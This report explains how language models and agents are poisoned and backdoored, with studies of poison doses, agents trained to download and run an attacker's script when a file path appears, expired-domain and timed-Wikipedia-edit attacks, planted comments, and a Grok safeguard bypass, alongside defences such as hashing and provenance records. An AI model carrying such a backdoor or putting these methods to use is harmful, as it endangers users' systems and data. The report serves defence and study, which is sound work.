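# Defending language models against poisoning, and the market for startups that sell the defences

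## What model poisoning is and where it enters

Model poisoning is tampering with an AI model's training data, or with the finished model, so that the model misbehaves in a way the attacker has chosen. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots and software agents, are exposed to it because they learn from more text than anyone can check. A poisoned chatbot might write nonsense or give bad advice, but a poisoned agent can do more harm because it can edit files and run commands. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained agents that fetched and ran an attacker's program when a certain kind of text appeared in their input, and otherwise worked normally.

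Definitions of "model poisoning" vary. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, uses the term only for direct changes to a model or its training process, and calls tampering with the training data "data poisoning". Microsoft uses "model poisoning" for any hidden behaviour that an attacker embeds in a model during training. The broader sense suits a defender better, since in either case the problem is a model that has learned something it should not have.

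### How a language model is made, and who could tamper with it

A language model consists of weights, which are very large tables of numbers, and code that uses them to predict the next piece of text. Training software sets the weights by showing the model examples, measuring how badly it predicts them and adjusting the weights to reduce the error. Anyone who supplies examples therefore has some influence over the weights.

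Language models are built in stages, and according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), different developers sometimes carry out different stages. In the first stage, pretraining, the developer collects an immense amount of text, mostly from the web, filters it, and trains a model on it for weeks or months. The resulting base model has absorbed a great deal of information but does not yet behave like an assistant. In post-training, the developer turns it into one by showing it good answers to imitate (supervised fine-tuning) and then rewarding it for outputs that people prefer or that a program can check (reinforcement learning).

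A customer may then fine-tune the model again on its own smaller dataset, such as support tickets or agent traces, which are records of what an AI agent saw and did during a task. Some developers publish the weights for anyone to download, run and alter, while others keep them and sell access over the internet. Finally, someone builds the model into a product and adds filters, web access or the tools that make it an agent. They often train it further on user reports.

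| Stage | Who could tamper | What they could change |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Anyone whose web pages the developer collects, including a buyer of a lapsed web address on a dataset's list | Some documents, with no view of the model |
| Post-training | People who write or rate answers, data suppliers, staff | Some examples or ratings |
| Customer fine-tuning | Whoever supplies the dataset, or a user of a provider's fine-tuning service | Some or all examples, but not the weights directly |
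| Release and sharing | Anyone who uploads a model to a public repository | All the weights |
| Use as a chatbot or agent | Anyone who writes text that the system reads | The input only |
| Updates | Users whose conversations or reports feed later training | Some examples |

The person who uploads a model has by far the most control. Attackers can also use adapters, which are small add-on files that hold changes to a model's weights. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes attackers who publish a backdoored adapter and wait for others to merge it into their own models. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues point out in *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026) that training is so expensive that people share models widely, so one compromised model can reach many downstream users.

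Someone who writes a web page has the least control, but what they slip into the pretraining text can survive the developer's own careful post-training. Hu and colleagues assumed an attacker who could add documents making up at most 0.1% of that text, and who knew nothing about the model's design, its later training or the software around it. They then put the pretrained models through three steps of clean post-training. The behaviour the attacker wanted hardly showed in the base models, which had not yet learned the format of a conversation with a user. It emerged when the first step taught them that format, and the two later steps did little to remove it.

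Outsiders usually cannot tell which of these openings a given model was exposed to. Some developers document their training in detail, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that the public knows little about how most advanced models are made.

### Backdoor, trigger and payload

The hardest kind of poisoning to find is a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a model shows only under a condition the attacker has set. This condition, called the trigger, can be a word, a string of characters, a topic or a situation. What the model then does is called the payload. In the agents that Hu and colleagues built, the payload was a command that downloads and runs a script from the attacker's website. The attacker can rewrite the script at any time, and so can change the harm long after losing access to the model.

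Bullwinkel and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, write the definition like this:

$$
p_\theta(y \mid x) = \begin{cases} p^{t}_\theta(y \mid x) & \text{if } T \in x \\ p^{b}_\theta(y \mid x) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}
$$

Here *x* is the input, *y* the output, *θ* the weights and *T* the trigger. A language model assigns a probability to each possible output for a given input, and *p* is that distribution. When the input contains the trigger, the model follows the target distribution *p^t*, which the attacker chose. Otherwise, the same weights produce the baseline distribution *p^b*, which is the model's normal behaviour.

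The notation *T ∈ x* suits a fixed string, but many triggers are not fixed. Hu and colleagues compared rare-string triggers with ordinary-string triggers. A rare-string trigger is a sequence of characters that never appears in ordinary text, so the attacker has to plant it somewhere the agent will read it. An ordinary-string trigger occurs naturally at the target. Hu and colleagues used any file path that included a particular company's name, so the victim's own computer supplies the trigger and the attacker has to do nothing further. The trigger also worked on paths that did not appear in the poisoned documents.

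Li and colleagues list themes, long text templates and cues that carry across languages, and conclude that a trigger is better understood as a conditional pattern than as a string. An older definition, in *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017), fits these examples better because it lets the attacker choose any property of the input. It uses a function that returns 1 when an input has that property and 0 when it does not. This definition still does not cover a backdoor cited in *You Are the Trigger* (2026) that activates when someone fine-tunes the model, because fine-tuning is not a property of the input.

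Poisoning can also do harm without a trigger, for instance by making a model generally less likely to refuse dangerous requests. Li and colleagues call this safety alignment drift. Drift alone does not prove an attack, because harmless fine-tuning examples also sometimes weakened a model's safety training in their experiments.

### Why ordinary testing misses a backdoor

Developers and buyers normally judge a model by scoring its answers to test questions. If none of the questions contains the trigger, the test measures only how the model behaves without it. An attacker who wants the model accepted will make sure it does well on such tests. Gu and colleagues include this in their definition of the attack, which requires the backdoored model to reach the accuracy the user demands on data the attacker has never seen.

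The poisoned agents trained by Hu and colleagues performed about as well as unpoisoned ones and rarely produced the payload without the trigger. After pretraining, the poisoned models with 4 billion weights averaged 58.5% on five standard benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for an unpoisoned model of the same size. After post-training, the poisoned agents got the opening of a terminal command right 67.2% of the time and the whole command right 11.5% of the time, compared with 64.6% and 11.9% for the unpoisoned agents. The poisoned agents never produced the payload on that test. On tasks that matched the attack scenario but lacked the trigger, they produced it in at most 0.06% of samples.

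Testing a poisoned model on more ordinary inputs does little to reveal its trigger. If the trigger appears in one of every million such inputs, a tester who runs 10,000 has about a 1% chance of encountering it, and must then notice that the odd answer was more than an ordinary mistake. If the trigger is something like a company's name in a file path, testers at other companies may never encounter it.

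Letting a model write freely can also fail to reveal a backdoor. In an experiment for *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026), researchers drew 512 short passages from a backdoored model without giving it a prompt. The trigger was obsessive talk about a fictional franchise. Only one passage was related to it, a plain question about a Harry Potter title, and it would not have activated the backdoor. The experiment covered a single backdoor, and the odds of exposing one vary. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that some models repeat their poisoned training examples quite freely under the right prompt.

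Cruder poisoning, which degrades a classifier's answers in general, is easier to catch. Vassilev and colleagues describe such attacks as usually detectable because they lower the standard accuracy figures.

### Malware, prompt injection and false documents

People often confuse poisoning with three other attacks, which call for different defences. One is malware, which an attacker hides in a model file or its accompanying data so that loading the model runs it. Malware scanners look for malicious code, but a poisoned model's files may contain only numbers, so a clean scan is no evidence of how the model will behave.

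Prompt injection happens while the model is in use. A language model receives its instructions and the material it is working on through the same channel, so it can treat a malicious sentence in a web page or an email as an instruction. The attack does not change the model's weights, so the model behaves as before once the text is removed, whereas the fault in a poisoned model is present in every conversation and every copy.

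In retrieval-augmented generation, software searches a database for relevant documents and adds them to the model's input before it answers. An attacker who can write false documents to that database can make a sound model give wrong answers, and deleting the documents fixes the problem. The documents poison a model in the strict sense only if someone later trains it on them.

As Vassilev and colleagues define the terms, poisoning requires control of the training data or the model, while prompt injection requires only the ability to send the model queries or edit something it will read. An attacker can still combine the two. Hu and colleagues delivered their rare-string trigger inside snippets such as ticket excerpts, chat messages and log files attached to a harmless task, which is how a prompt injection would arrive. A filter that looks for hostile instructions might well let such a snippet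 through, because a trigger need not contain instructions.

### Measuring attacks and detectors

Suppose a company runs a detector over 10,020 fine-tuning documents, 20 of which are poisoned. The detector flags 18 of the poisoned documents and 100 of the clean ones. Its true positive rate, the share of poisoned documents it flags, is 18 out of 20, or 90%. Its false positive rate, the share of clean documents it flags, is 100 out of 10,000, or 1%.

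Only 18 of the 118 flagged documents, about 15%, are poisoned, so a reviewer spends most of their time on clean ones. Two poisoned documents also get through. This ratio gets worse as poison becomes rarer or the dataset grows. At the same 1% false-positive rate, a billion clean documents would produce ten million false alarms.

The attack success rate is the share of prompts containing the trigger for which the model does what the attacker wanted, so it measures the model rather than the detector. If a model receives 200 such prompts and delivers the payload on 50, the rate is 25%. Only someone who knows the trigger can run this test, so published figures generally come from researchers who planted the backdoor themselves.

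For their largest agent, Hu and colleagues report a success rate of 92.7% with the file-path trigger and 10.5% with the rare string. They ran each prompt 32 times and counted a success if any run produced the payload, so an agent that delivered the payload on just 5% of independent attempts would score about 81%. They count this way because a deployed agent meets the trigger many times and the attacker needs to succeed only once. The resulting rates are fair estimates of the attacker's prospects, but they aren't comparable to rates from single attempts.

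### History

The earliest poisoning attacks targeted security software. In 2006 Perdisci and colleagues used fake network traffic to mislead a system that learned to recognise computer worms, and Nelson and colleagues later added words from legitimate mail to spam until a spam filter began to block real messages. In 2013 Geigel hid a trojan, another name for a backdoor, in a neural network. In 2016 Twitter users corrupted Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from its conversations, in less than a day. The modern form of the attack dates from 2017, when Gu and colleagues built a street-sign classifier that mistook stop signs for speed limits if they had a particular sticker on them. It lost less than one percentage point of accuracy on clean images, and after retraining on Swedish signs its accuracy still fell by 25% on average when the trigger was present. In *Weight Poisoning Attacks on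 Pre-trained Models*, Kurita, Michel and Neubig (2020) extended the attack to pretrained language models, with backdoors that worked once a user had fine-tuned the model, and called for a way to prove that weights are genuine. In 2024 Hubinger and colleagues showed that backdoors in "sleeper agents" can survive safety training, and in 2025 Souly and colleagues found that about 250 documents were enough to poison models of quite different sizes. In October 2026 Hu and colleagues presented the first agents in which poisoned pretraining text alone led a model to run an attacker's commands.

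## Estimating who could poison a model and how much it takes

An organisation's exposure to poisoning depends on who can reach its training data or weights, how much poisoned data they would need to add, and what the model would then do. The amount is hard to interpret without the other two. Ten examples can be enough for someone who already has the weights, but someone who can only publish web pages can get inconsistent results even with half a million documents.

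An attacker who publishes poison on the web also has to publish more pages than the attack needs, because developers collect only part of the web and discard much of what they collect. If an attack needs *N* documents in the final dataset, and a share *f* of the attacker's pages gets that far, the attacker has to publish about *N/f* pages. With *f* at 1%, an attack that needs 250 documents takes 25,000 pages, and one that needs 500,000 documents takes 50 million. Estimates of *N* don't account for this loss because they come from experiments in which researchers put the poison straight into the dataset.

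### How many documents a simple backdoor takes

Researchers used to express the amount of poisoned text an attack needs as a percentage of the training data. In 2024, Zhang and colleagues showed that an attacker who controls 0.1% of the pretraining text can plant several kinds of backdoor. Percentages make larger models look safer, because they train on more text and an attacker would have to write more to reach the same percentage. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested the assumption that attackers need a fixed percentage in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, by keeping the number of poisoned documents the same while increasing the amount of clean text.

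They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch. The standard runs used about 20 tokens per weight (a token is a word or part of a word), a common ratio for using computing power efficiently. They also trained the two smaller models on half and twice that amount, so the datasets ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each dataset at random positions and ran every combination three times, producing 72 models.

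The backdoor made a model write gibberish after a trigger phrase. To measure the effect, the researchers had each model continue 300 ordinary passages, with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of the continuations. Perplexity measures how improbable a text is, so gibberish has a high perplexity. The text was visibly damaged once perplexity rose by 50. With 250 poisoned documents, the increase passed 200 at every model size, while 100 documents did not reliably plant the backdoor in any model.

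Those 250 documents contain about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the standard dataset for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. If the largest model had needed the same percentage as the smallest, the attacker would have needed about 5,400 documents. Of the three doses tested, 250 documents was the smallest that worked, so the real threshold may be lower. The AI company Anthropic ran the study with the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, and charts it published alongside the study show the 7-billion-parameter and 13-billion-parameter models beginning to write gibberish after roughly 100 to 125 poisoned documents.

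Souly and colleagues also tested whether the pattern held for attacks that don't produce gibberish. They trained a half-trained public model with 6.9 billion weights to switch from English to German on a trigger, with poison making up from 0.1% to 5% of the training text. Again, success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model was trained on. The attack needed more poisoned examples when many were packed into the same training step, perhaps because a model has to adjust its weights a certain number of times to learn the behaviour. An attacker who scatters pages across the web is unlikely to have this problem.

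The same held in fine-tuning. The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open-weight assistant from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. For a given number of poisoned examples, raising the number of clean ones from 1,000 to 100,000 made very little difference. They found the same in GPT-3.5-turbo, which they could fine-tune only through OpenAI's service. A company therefore gets little protection from having outsiders supply only 1% of its fine-tuning data. In a dataset of 100,000 examples, 1% is 1,000, and Wan and colleagues needed as few as 100 to make a language model treat chosen words as negative. There has been much less research on how easily an attacker could get into such a dataset, for instance by working for a contractor that writes the examples.

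Souly and colleagues did not put their pretrained models through realistic post-training, so they do not know whether the backdoors would have survived it. They also say they have not shown a complete attack from web page to finished product. Further pretraining on clean text slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed in the poison. Anthropic adds that the pattern may not hold for larger models, or for behaviours such as writing vulnerable code, which earlier researchers had found harder to plant than gibberish. It also argues that the main obstacle for attackers has always been getting pages into the dataset, rather than the number of pages they need, because someone who could guarantee one page's inclusion could simply make that page longer.

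### How much a harmful action takes

Hu and colleagues tested a more dangerous behaviour and tracked it through to a finished agent. They trained three models from scratch on the Qwen3 design, with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights. They used the same 100 billion tokens for each, taken from FineWeb, a public collection of filtered web text. Poison made up 0.1% of those tokens, or roughly 500,000 short documents. The researchers then used only clean data to turn the models into terminal agents. They fine-tuned the models on sample tasks, trained them to prefer safer answers, and finished with reinforcement learning on terminal commands that a program could check.

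The table gives the results for the more effective kind of poison after all of this post-training. In the "32 tries" columns, a prompt again counts as a success if any of the 32 attempts produced the payload, the command that runs the attacker's script.

| Model size | File-path trigger, 32 tries | Range over three training runs | File-path trigger, single try | Rare-string trigger, 32 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
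| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.5–30.6% | 0.7% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 24.4–83.5% | 10.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 87.9–96.7% | 50.9% | 10.5% |

Even on a single try, the largest agent ran the command about half the time. Yet about 7% of prompts never produced the payload in 32 tries, which would almost never happen if every prompt had the same chance of success. Some requests evidently trigger the backdoor much more readily than others. For the two smaller models, the outcome also depended heavily on random details of the training run.

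All three models were trained on the same amount of text with the same share of poison, so their size is the most likely reason for the rise in success. Hu and colleagues suspect that larger models are better at retaining a rarely seen association through later training. They expect commercial models, which are far larger, to be at least as vulnerable, but they could not afford to test this. They also left out the extra training on high-quality text that many developers now do between pretraining and post-training.

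The attack's success depended heavily on how the poison was worded. Some of the documents were sample conversations in which an assistant met the trigger and responded with the payload. Others stated the link between trigger and payload as a fact, in ordinary technical prose. In the 4-billion model, the prose statements produced the 92.7% success rate with the file-path trigger, while sample conversations produced 3.2%. With the rare string, the figures were 10.5% and 0.0%. The researchers' explanation is that clean post-training consists of many other conversations, which overwrite a habit of replying in a certain way but contain nothing to correct a false belief. The more effective wording is also harder for defenders to find, because prose is harder to pick out of a web dataset than a chat transcript.

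The gap between the two triggers, 92.7% against 10.5%, is harder to interpret because the researchers tested them on different tasks. The prompts with the file-path trigger asked for help setting up software, which normally involves downloading and running a script. The prompts with the rare string asked for unrelated chores such as listing files, and the researchers removed requests to download or install anything. Some of the gap may therefore come from the task rather than the trigger.

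The controls are strong evidence that the poison caused the behaviour. Hu and colleagues put unpoisoned models through the same training, and these never produced the payload, with or without a trigger. The poisoned agents hardly ever produced it on the rare-string chores without the trigger. The trigger-free tests did not include set-up requests that mention another company's path, the closest comparison for the more successful trigger, so it is less certain how narrowly that trigger works.

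### What "near-constant" covers

The two papers can seem to disagree, since 250 documents were enough for Souly and colleagues but far too few for Hu and colleagues. The next table lists the doses. The token counts for the agents are calculated from the poison's share of a 100-billion-token dataset.

| Experiment | Poisoned documents | Poisoned tokens | Share of dataset | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
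| Souly and colleagues, 13 billion weights, gibberish | 250 | 420,000 | 0.00016% | Reliable, measured before post-training |
| Hu and colleagues, 4 billion weights, file path | 250 | 50,000 | 0.00005% | 0% of prompts after post-training |
| Same model size, rare string | 2,500 | 500,000 | 0.0005% | 1.4% |
| Same model size, rare string | 50,000 | 10 million | 0.01% | 0.8% |
| Same model size, rare string | about 500,000 | 100 million | 0.1% | 20.0% |

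In the last three rows, which use the same poison design and random seed, success rose substantially with the amount of poison. Increasing the number of poisoned documents 200-fold, from 2,500 to about 500,000, raised the success rate about 14-fold. Measured by single attempts, success rose about 57-fold, from 0.07% to 3.96%. The 20% figure somewhat overstates what an attacker could expect, because it comes from the most successful of three training runs, and the three averaged 10.5%.

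The small percentages are uncertain because, with 1,000 test prompts, 1.4% is only 14 prompts and 0.8% is only 8. It also makes little sense that twenty times more poison would do less. Hu and colleagues attribute this to chance, since they trained only one model at each of the lower doses. Pretraining one 4-billion-parameter model took them four and a half days on 16 high-end processors. The 14 prompts are still probably a real effect, because the same tasks without the trigger never produced the payload. With 250 documents, none of five models at three sizes produced it.

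Comparing document counts is also misleading because the documents differed in length. Those for the agents averaged about 200 tokens, against about 1,680 for the gibberish experiment, so 2,500 of the short ones contain only slightly more text than 250 of the long ones. About the same amount of poisoned text therefore produced a reliable gibberish backdoor in one case and a command that ran on 1.4% of prompts in the other. The experiments also differed in payload, trigger, model and measure of success, and only the agents had gone through post-training, so we can't tell from these two papers how much each difference contributed.

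"Near-constant" therefore means only that, for a given behaviour measured at the same point in training, adding clean text does not raise the number of poisoned documents an attacker needs, at least up to 13 billion weights and 260 billion tokens. Some backdoors may take more than 250 documents, a backdoor that appears during pretraining may not reach the customer, and extra poisoned documents may still help the attacker.

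It is not yet known whether the number of poisoned documents needed also stays constant for harmful actions. Testing this would require finding the number that gives equal success on datasets of several sizes. A few runs by Hu and colleagues suggest that the number is not constant. 50,000 documents gave 20.8% success in a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on 40 billion tokens, but only 0.8% in the 4-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion. The comparison is inconclusive because it uses one run of each model, and results varied fivefold between otherwise identical runs of the larger model.

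Who could poison a model depends on whether the attack needs a fixed number of documents or a fixed share of the training data. Suppose a model trains on 10 trillion tokens. If a small, fixed number of documents is enough, one person could write them in an afternoon with a chatbot's help. If the attack needs 0.1% of the text, it needs 10 billion tokens, or about 50 million documents of the length that Hu and colleagues used. The attacker would then have to run a large automated publishing operation or tamper with a major source of training data. A cautious developer would assume that a small number of documents can teach a model a simple behaviour, and would treat the threshold for harmful actions as unknown but above 250 short documents for the models tested so far.

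### Poisoning a model that the attacker already holds

Someone who downloads an open-weight model faces none of these difficulties. They choose all the training examples, decide when training stops, and can test the backdoor before publishing the result. In July 2026 Katie Paxton-Fear, a cybersecurity lecturer at Manchester Metropolitan University and security advocate at the software-security company Semgrep, demonstrated a poisoning attack on an open-weight model that took about an hour and cost less than $100, according to *This experiment shows how easy it is to poison an open-weight AI* (Priyadarshini, 2026), on the technology site Digital Trends.

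Ten malicious training examples were enough to poison a model, according to ThreatCluster's *AI Supply Chain Attacks and Model Poisoning Threats* (2026), an automated summary of security news. Accounts of the payload vary. ThreatCluster describes a model that executes remote code, whereas Antipov's *Доверяете коду от искусственного интеллекта?* (2026), an article on the Russian site SecurityLab, describes the danger as vulnerabilities in the code that an AI model writes. The difference matters to a buyer because vulnerable code does harm only after someone accepts and uses it, so a reviewer has a chance to catch it first.

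The figures of ten examples and 250 documents are estimates for different attacks. Paxton-Fear started from a finished model and controlled its training, while the web author in the pretraining experiments has to influence a model that somebody else is building. The price and the number of examples also don't show how reliably the backdoor works, or whether it would survive further fine-tuning by a customer.

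A similar demonstration suggests that the choice of model offers little protection. In *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, published by the security company AISLE, Mada used a single adapter to give each of five open-weight models of different designs a backdoor that worked only in a certain context. The models otherwise behaved normally. AISLE has a commercial interest in the threat, but the finding fits the academic work. Choosing a larger model may not help either, since Bowen and colleagues, whom Souly and colleagues cite, concluded that larger models are more susceptible to poisoning than smaller ones.

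At this point the amount of poison barely affects the estimate. Distribution limits the attacker, because someone has to choose the tampered model over the original and then use it where the payload can do damage. A company that takes models only from their original developers, and checks that the files are the ones the developer released, avoids most of this risk, though it is still exposed to any poisoning that happened during the developer's own training. If a company's engineers try out whatever is popular on a public repository, the company should assume that an attacker can make any number of poisoned models.

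### Attempts and effects outside the laboratory

Poisoning also happens outside research, but the evidence for it is of very mixed quality. To prove that an attempt worked, someone has to show that the poison reached the training data and caused the trained model to behave differently. The evidence is nearly that strong for Microsoft's Tay, because the chatbot learned directly from its users and misbehaved in public. Poisoning is harder to prove in models that train for months on text from the whole web.

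Some activists now publish poison on purpose. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* describes people who hope to make the major chatbots useless by corrupting their training data, and warns of collateral damage. The article is evidence that some people have a motive and are open about it, but not that any chatbot has become worse. The finding about 250 documents is less encouraging for the activists than it may seem, because the models in that experiment wrote gibberish only after the trigger and wrote normally otherwise. Making a model worse at everything is a different goal, and the backdoor experiments don't show how much poison it would take.

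The activists' pages could still end up in someone's training data. Hu and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by Graf and colleagues, who found that planted text can get into realistic web-collection pipelines. Smaller developers have less money for filtering, so they may well be more exposed than the companies the activists are targeting.

Public model repositories provide firmer evidence of hostile activity, though the cases involve malware in model files rather than poisoned training. Trend Micro's *Exploiting Trust in Open-Source AI* reports that the security company JFrog found malicious code in 400 of more than a million models on the repository Hugging Face, or about one in 2,500. These cases show that people upload harmful models to places where customers will find them, a step that demonstrations like Paxton-Fear's leave out.

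Even if poison had changed a commercial model, it would be hard to prove. Hu and colleagues could compare their poisoned agents with unpoisoned ones that had gone through the same training, but outsiders have no clean copy of a commercial model and usually cannot see its training data. A chatbot that repeats a planted claim may have just found it through web search. Asking again with search switched off helps rule that out, but it cannot reveal a backdoor whose trigger the tester doesn't know. A shortage of confirmed cases would therefore be weak evidence that attacks are rare.

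A developer can investigate further by searching its dataset for the suspected text and training a small model with and without it. A negative result might not rule out an effect in a larger model. In the agent experiments, the same share of poison had a 92.7% success rate in the largest model but 13.1% in the smallest, and only 0.5% in one of the smallest model's three training runs.

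## Vetting pretraining data

Developers have the best chance of stopping poisoned web data before pretraining starts. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* that once a model has learned from the poisoned data, undoing the damage may mean retraining from scratch.

### Choosing sources

The most cautious advice is to train only on sources with a reputation to protect. *AI Data Security* (2025), guidance that the US National Security Agency issued with the FBI and agencies from Britain, Australia and New Zealand, recommends using authoritative sources as far as possible. It also recommends that organisations avoid web-crawled data for now if they lack the resources to check it.

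Developers of large language models can hardly follow that advice. Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, supplies all of the open dataset FineWeb and 97% of the documents available for another, Dolma 3. Wikipedia supplies 0.067% of Dolma 3's documents. A good encyclopedia article is more useful than a typical web page, but vetted reference works can't match the web's volume or its range of subjects and voices. Restricting the sources would remove most hobby forums, troubleshooting threads and informal speech from the training data, and the loss would be worst in languages with few reputable publishers.

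Reputable sources can also be tampered with, since anyone can edit Wikipedia. A compromise is to keep the open web but trust anonymous text less. Hu and colleagues suggest giving it less weight in training. Graf and colleagues suggest separating readers' comments from the page they appear on, so that the developer can drop them or filter them more strictly. Dropping the comments under a news article loses little useful text, but on a forum the users' posts are the content. A developer could also restrict sources only where a false statement would do the most harm, for example by taking installation commands from official documentation.

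Relying heavily on one open platform for training data has its own risk. Banerjee, who writes about AI security for the think tank IAPS, describes an apparent accident with Grok 4, a model trained on posts from the social network X. A security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator had posted many prompts there for bypassing models' safety training, and a short reference to the researcher's name was then enough to switch off Grok's safeguards. Banerjee's explanation that the posts caused this is plausible, but nobody has published a comparison with a copy of Grok trained without them.

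Some developers now get data directly from the publisher. Mistral has a three-year partnership with Wikimedia Enterprise, the commercial data service for Wikipedia and its sister projects, and Amazon is also a partner. Developers then know where the text came from, but not whether every edit is honest. In April 2026 Wikimedia Enterprise added a "revert risk" signal to its data from Wikidata, a database of facts that volunteers maintain. Developers could use such signals to hold back doubtful edits.

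### Recording provenance and freezing the data

For each document, a developer should record the web address, the time of collection, the tools that processed it and a cryptographic hash of the original page. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and changing a single character in the file produces a different code. With a modern method such as SHA-256, nobody knows a practical way to construct another file with the same hash. The NSA recommends keeping these records in a signed ledger that allows new entries but no changes to old ones, so that an intruder or a dishonest employee can't alter them unnoticed.

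Hashes matter most when a dataset is only a list of web addresses. Many collections of captioned images take this form because of copyright, privacy and storage costs, and each user downloads the images separately, perhaps years after the curator looked at them. In the meantime some of the domains expire, and anyone can buy them and put different content at the old addresses. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) calls this split-view poisoning, because the curator and the user see different versions of the same page.

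"Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical" found that an attacker could often control at least 0.01% of a dataset by buying expired domains for $60 a year. To see whether anyone would download content from such domains, the researchers bought six for each of ten datasets and logged the requests, without serving any poison. Over six months they counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. They also looked for signs that someone had already poisoned two of the datasets this way, and found none.

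The curator can stop this attack completely by publishing a hash of each file along with its address, provided the user's software discards any file that doesn't match. The check also discards files with harmless changes, such as resized photographs. Of 3.3 million images in one 2018 dataset, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hash. Looser "perceptual" hashes tolerate small changes, but an attacker can craft a poisoned image that still matches.

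Only some datasets have adopted hashes. The maintainers of six datasets began to publish SHA-256 hashes after Carlini and colleagues contacted them, and the researchers added a hash-checking option to img2dataset, the most popular download tool. Yet three large datasets released after the first version of their paper had no hashes. The maintainers of LAION-400M, one of the six, made the hash check optional because many users would rather have the extra images.

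A hash proves only that a file hasn't changed since someone computed the hash. COYO-700M took almost a year to collect, and on the day of its release 0.1% of its images were already on expired domains that an attacker could buy for less than $1,000. If an attacker had replaced those images before the release, hashes computed that day would have matched the replacements.

A developer that collects its own text can avoid the problem by saving each page on first download, hashing it, then filtering and training on that copy. If it filters one copy and downloads the pages again for training, it has not checked the text the model learns from. The NSA also advises verifying the stored data at the start of every training run and stopping the run if the check fails.

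### Edits timed to enter a snapshot

Saving a copy of a page doesn't help if the page was already poisoned when it was copied. Wikipedia's volunteers undo most vandalism quickly, but developers train on periodic snapshots of the site, which keep any vandalism present when they are taken. Carlini and colleagues showed that an attacker could time an edit to land just before the snapshot, an attack they call frontrunning.

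The English snapshots began on the 1st and 20th of each month, and the software copied articles in a fixed order at a steady pace. The researchers could usually use the public edit history to predict when it would reach a given article to within about 30 minutes. Using these predictions and data on how long editors take to undo changes, they estimated that an attacker could get malicious edits into 6.5% of English articles. For the other languages they studied, the figure ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%. They made no edits themselves. Wikipedia's limits on rapid editing would stop anyone from poisoning so many articles at once, but an attacker who needs only a few hundred pages would not have to poison that many.

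Two changes would make the attack harder. If the software copied articles in random order over 24 hours, an attacker would no longer know when to edit them. Editors take about 2.5 hours on average to catch vandalism, so they would undo roughly 90% of malicious edits in time. Alternatively, Wikipedia could hold each snapshot for a day and apply trusted editors' corrections before releasing it. Allowing a day for corrections instead of five minutes would raise the share of bad edits caught from 50% to 90%. Neither change would stop an edit subtle enough for editors to leave alone.

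Wikimedia, which runs Wikipedia, acknowledged the weakness before the researchers published it. It has since rebuilt the export system, and its download page now marks the old snapshots as deprecated, so the timings from 2022 may no longer apply. However, Wikimedia's plan for the new system, *Production-level file export (aka dump) of MW Content in XML*, lists dependable service as the aim and doesn't mention random order or a delay. Developers can protect themselves by comparing a snapshot with a later one and dropping any passage that editors removed in between.

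Hashes and delays don't solve the problem for the web as a whole, because Common Crawl has no trusted original to compare with and no editors to correct it. Carlini and colleagues and the NSA suggest trusting information only if it appears on many separate sites. That would stop someone who controls a few domains, but it could help an attacker who posts the same claim in thousands of comment sections.

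### Whether planted comments survive

Graf and colleagues studied comment sections as a route for poisoning pretraining data. They looked for comments on 181,857 pages from a December 2025 Common Crawl archive. To avoid posting anything on live websites, they replaced real comments in saved copies of the pages with short planted questions and answers. They then ran the copies through the public tools that produced Dolma 3.

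| Step | Share that gets through |
|---|---|
| The page has a comment section | 3.4% |
| The comment remains when software extracts the text | 71.9% |
| The page passes rules on length, repetition and symbols | 28.8% |
| The page passes the English-language filter | 40.4% |
| The page passes the quality filter | 47.1% |
| All steps together | 0.13% |

At a rate of 0.13%, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 poisoned ones into the dataset. But that count includes pages without comments, which an attacker would skip. Where comments exist, 3.9% of planted ones survive, so the attacker would need about 6,300 successful posts on pages the crawler later collects, which an automated campaign could manage.

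These numbers understate the difficulty of the attack in other ways. The planted comments averaged only 37.5 words, so 250 of them contain far less poison than the 250 long documents in the gibberish experiment by Souly and colleagues. In a separate count, only about 23% of pages with comment software accepted posts from people without an account, and the saved pages don't show whether the website's server runs spam protection. The results also come from a single set of filters, and the large AI companies may use stricter ones.

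The three filters did not distinguish poisoned pages from clean ones. Pages with planted comments passed 5.5% of the time and pages with their original comments 7.2%, a difference that Graf and colleagues did not consider significant. Most pages fail the filters for reasons unrelated to the comments, and using a language model to reword the planted comments over several rounds did not raise their pass rate.

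Advertising did not give attackers a way to poison pretraining data. Researchers found no text advertisements in more than a million advertising slots on Common Crawl pages, because browsers load the advertisements separately from the page.

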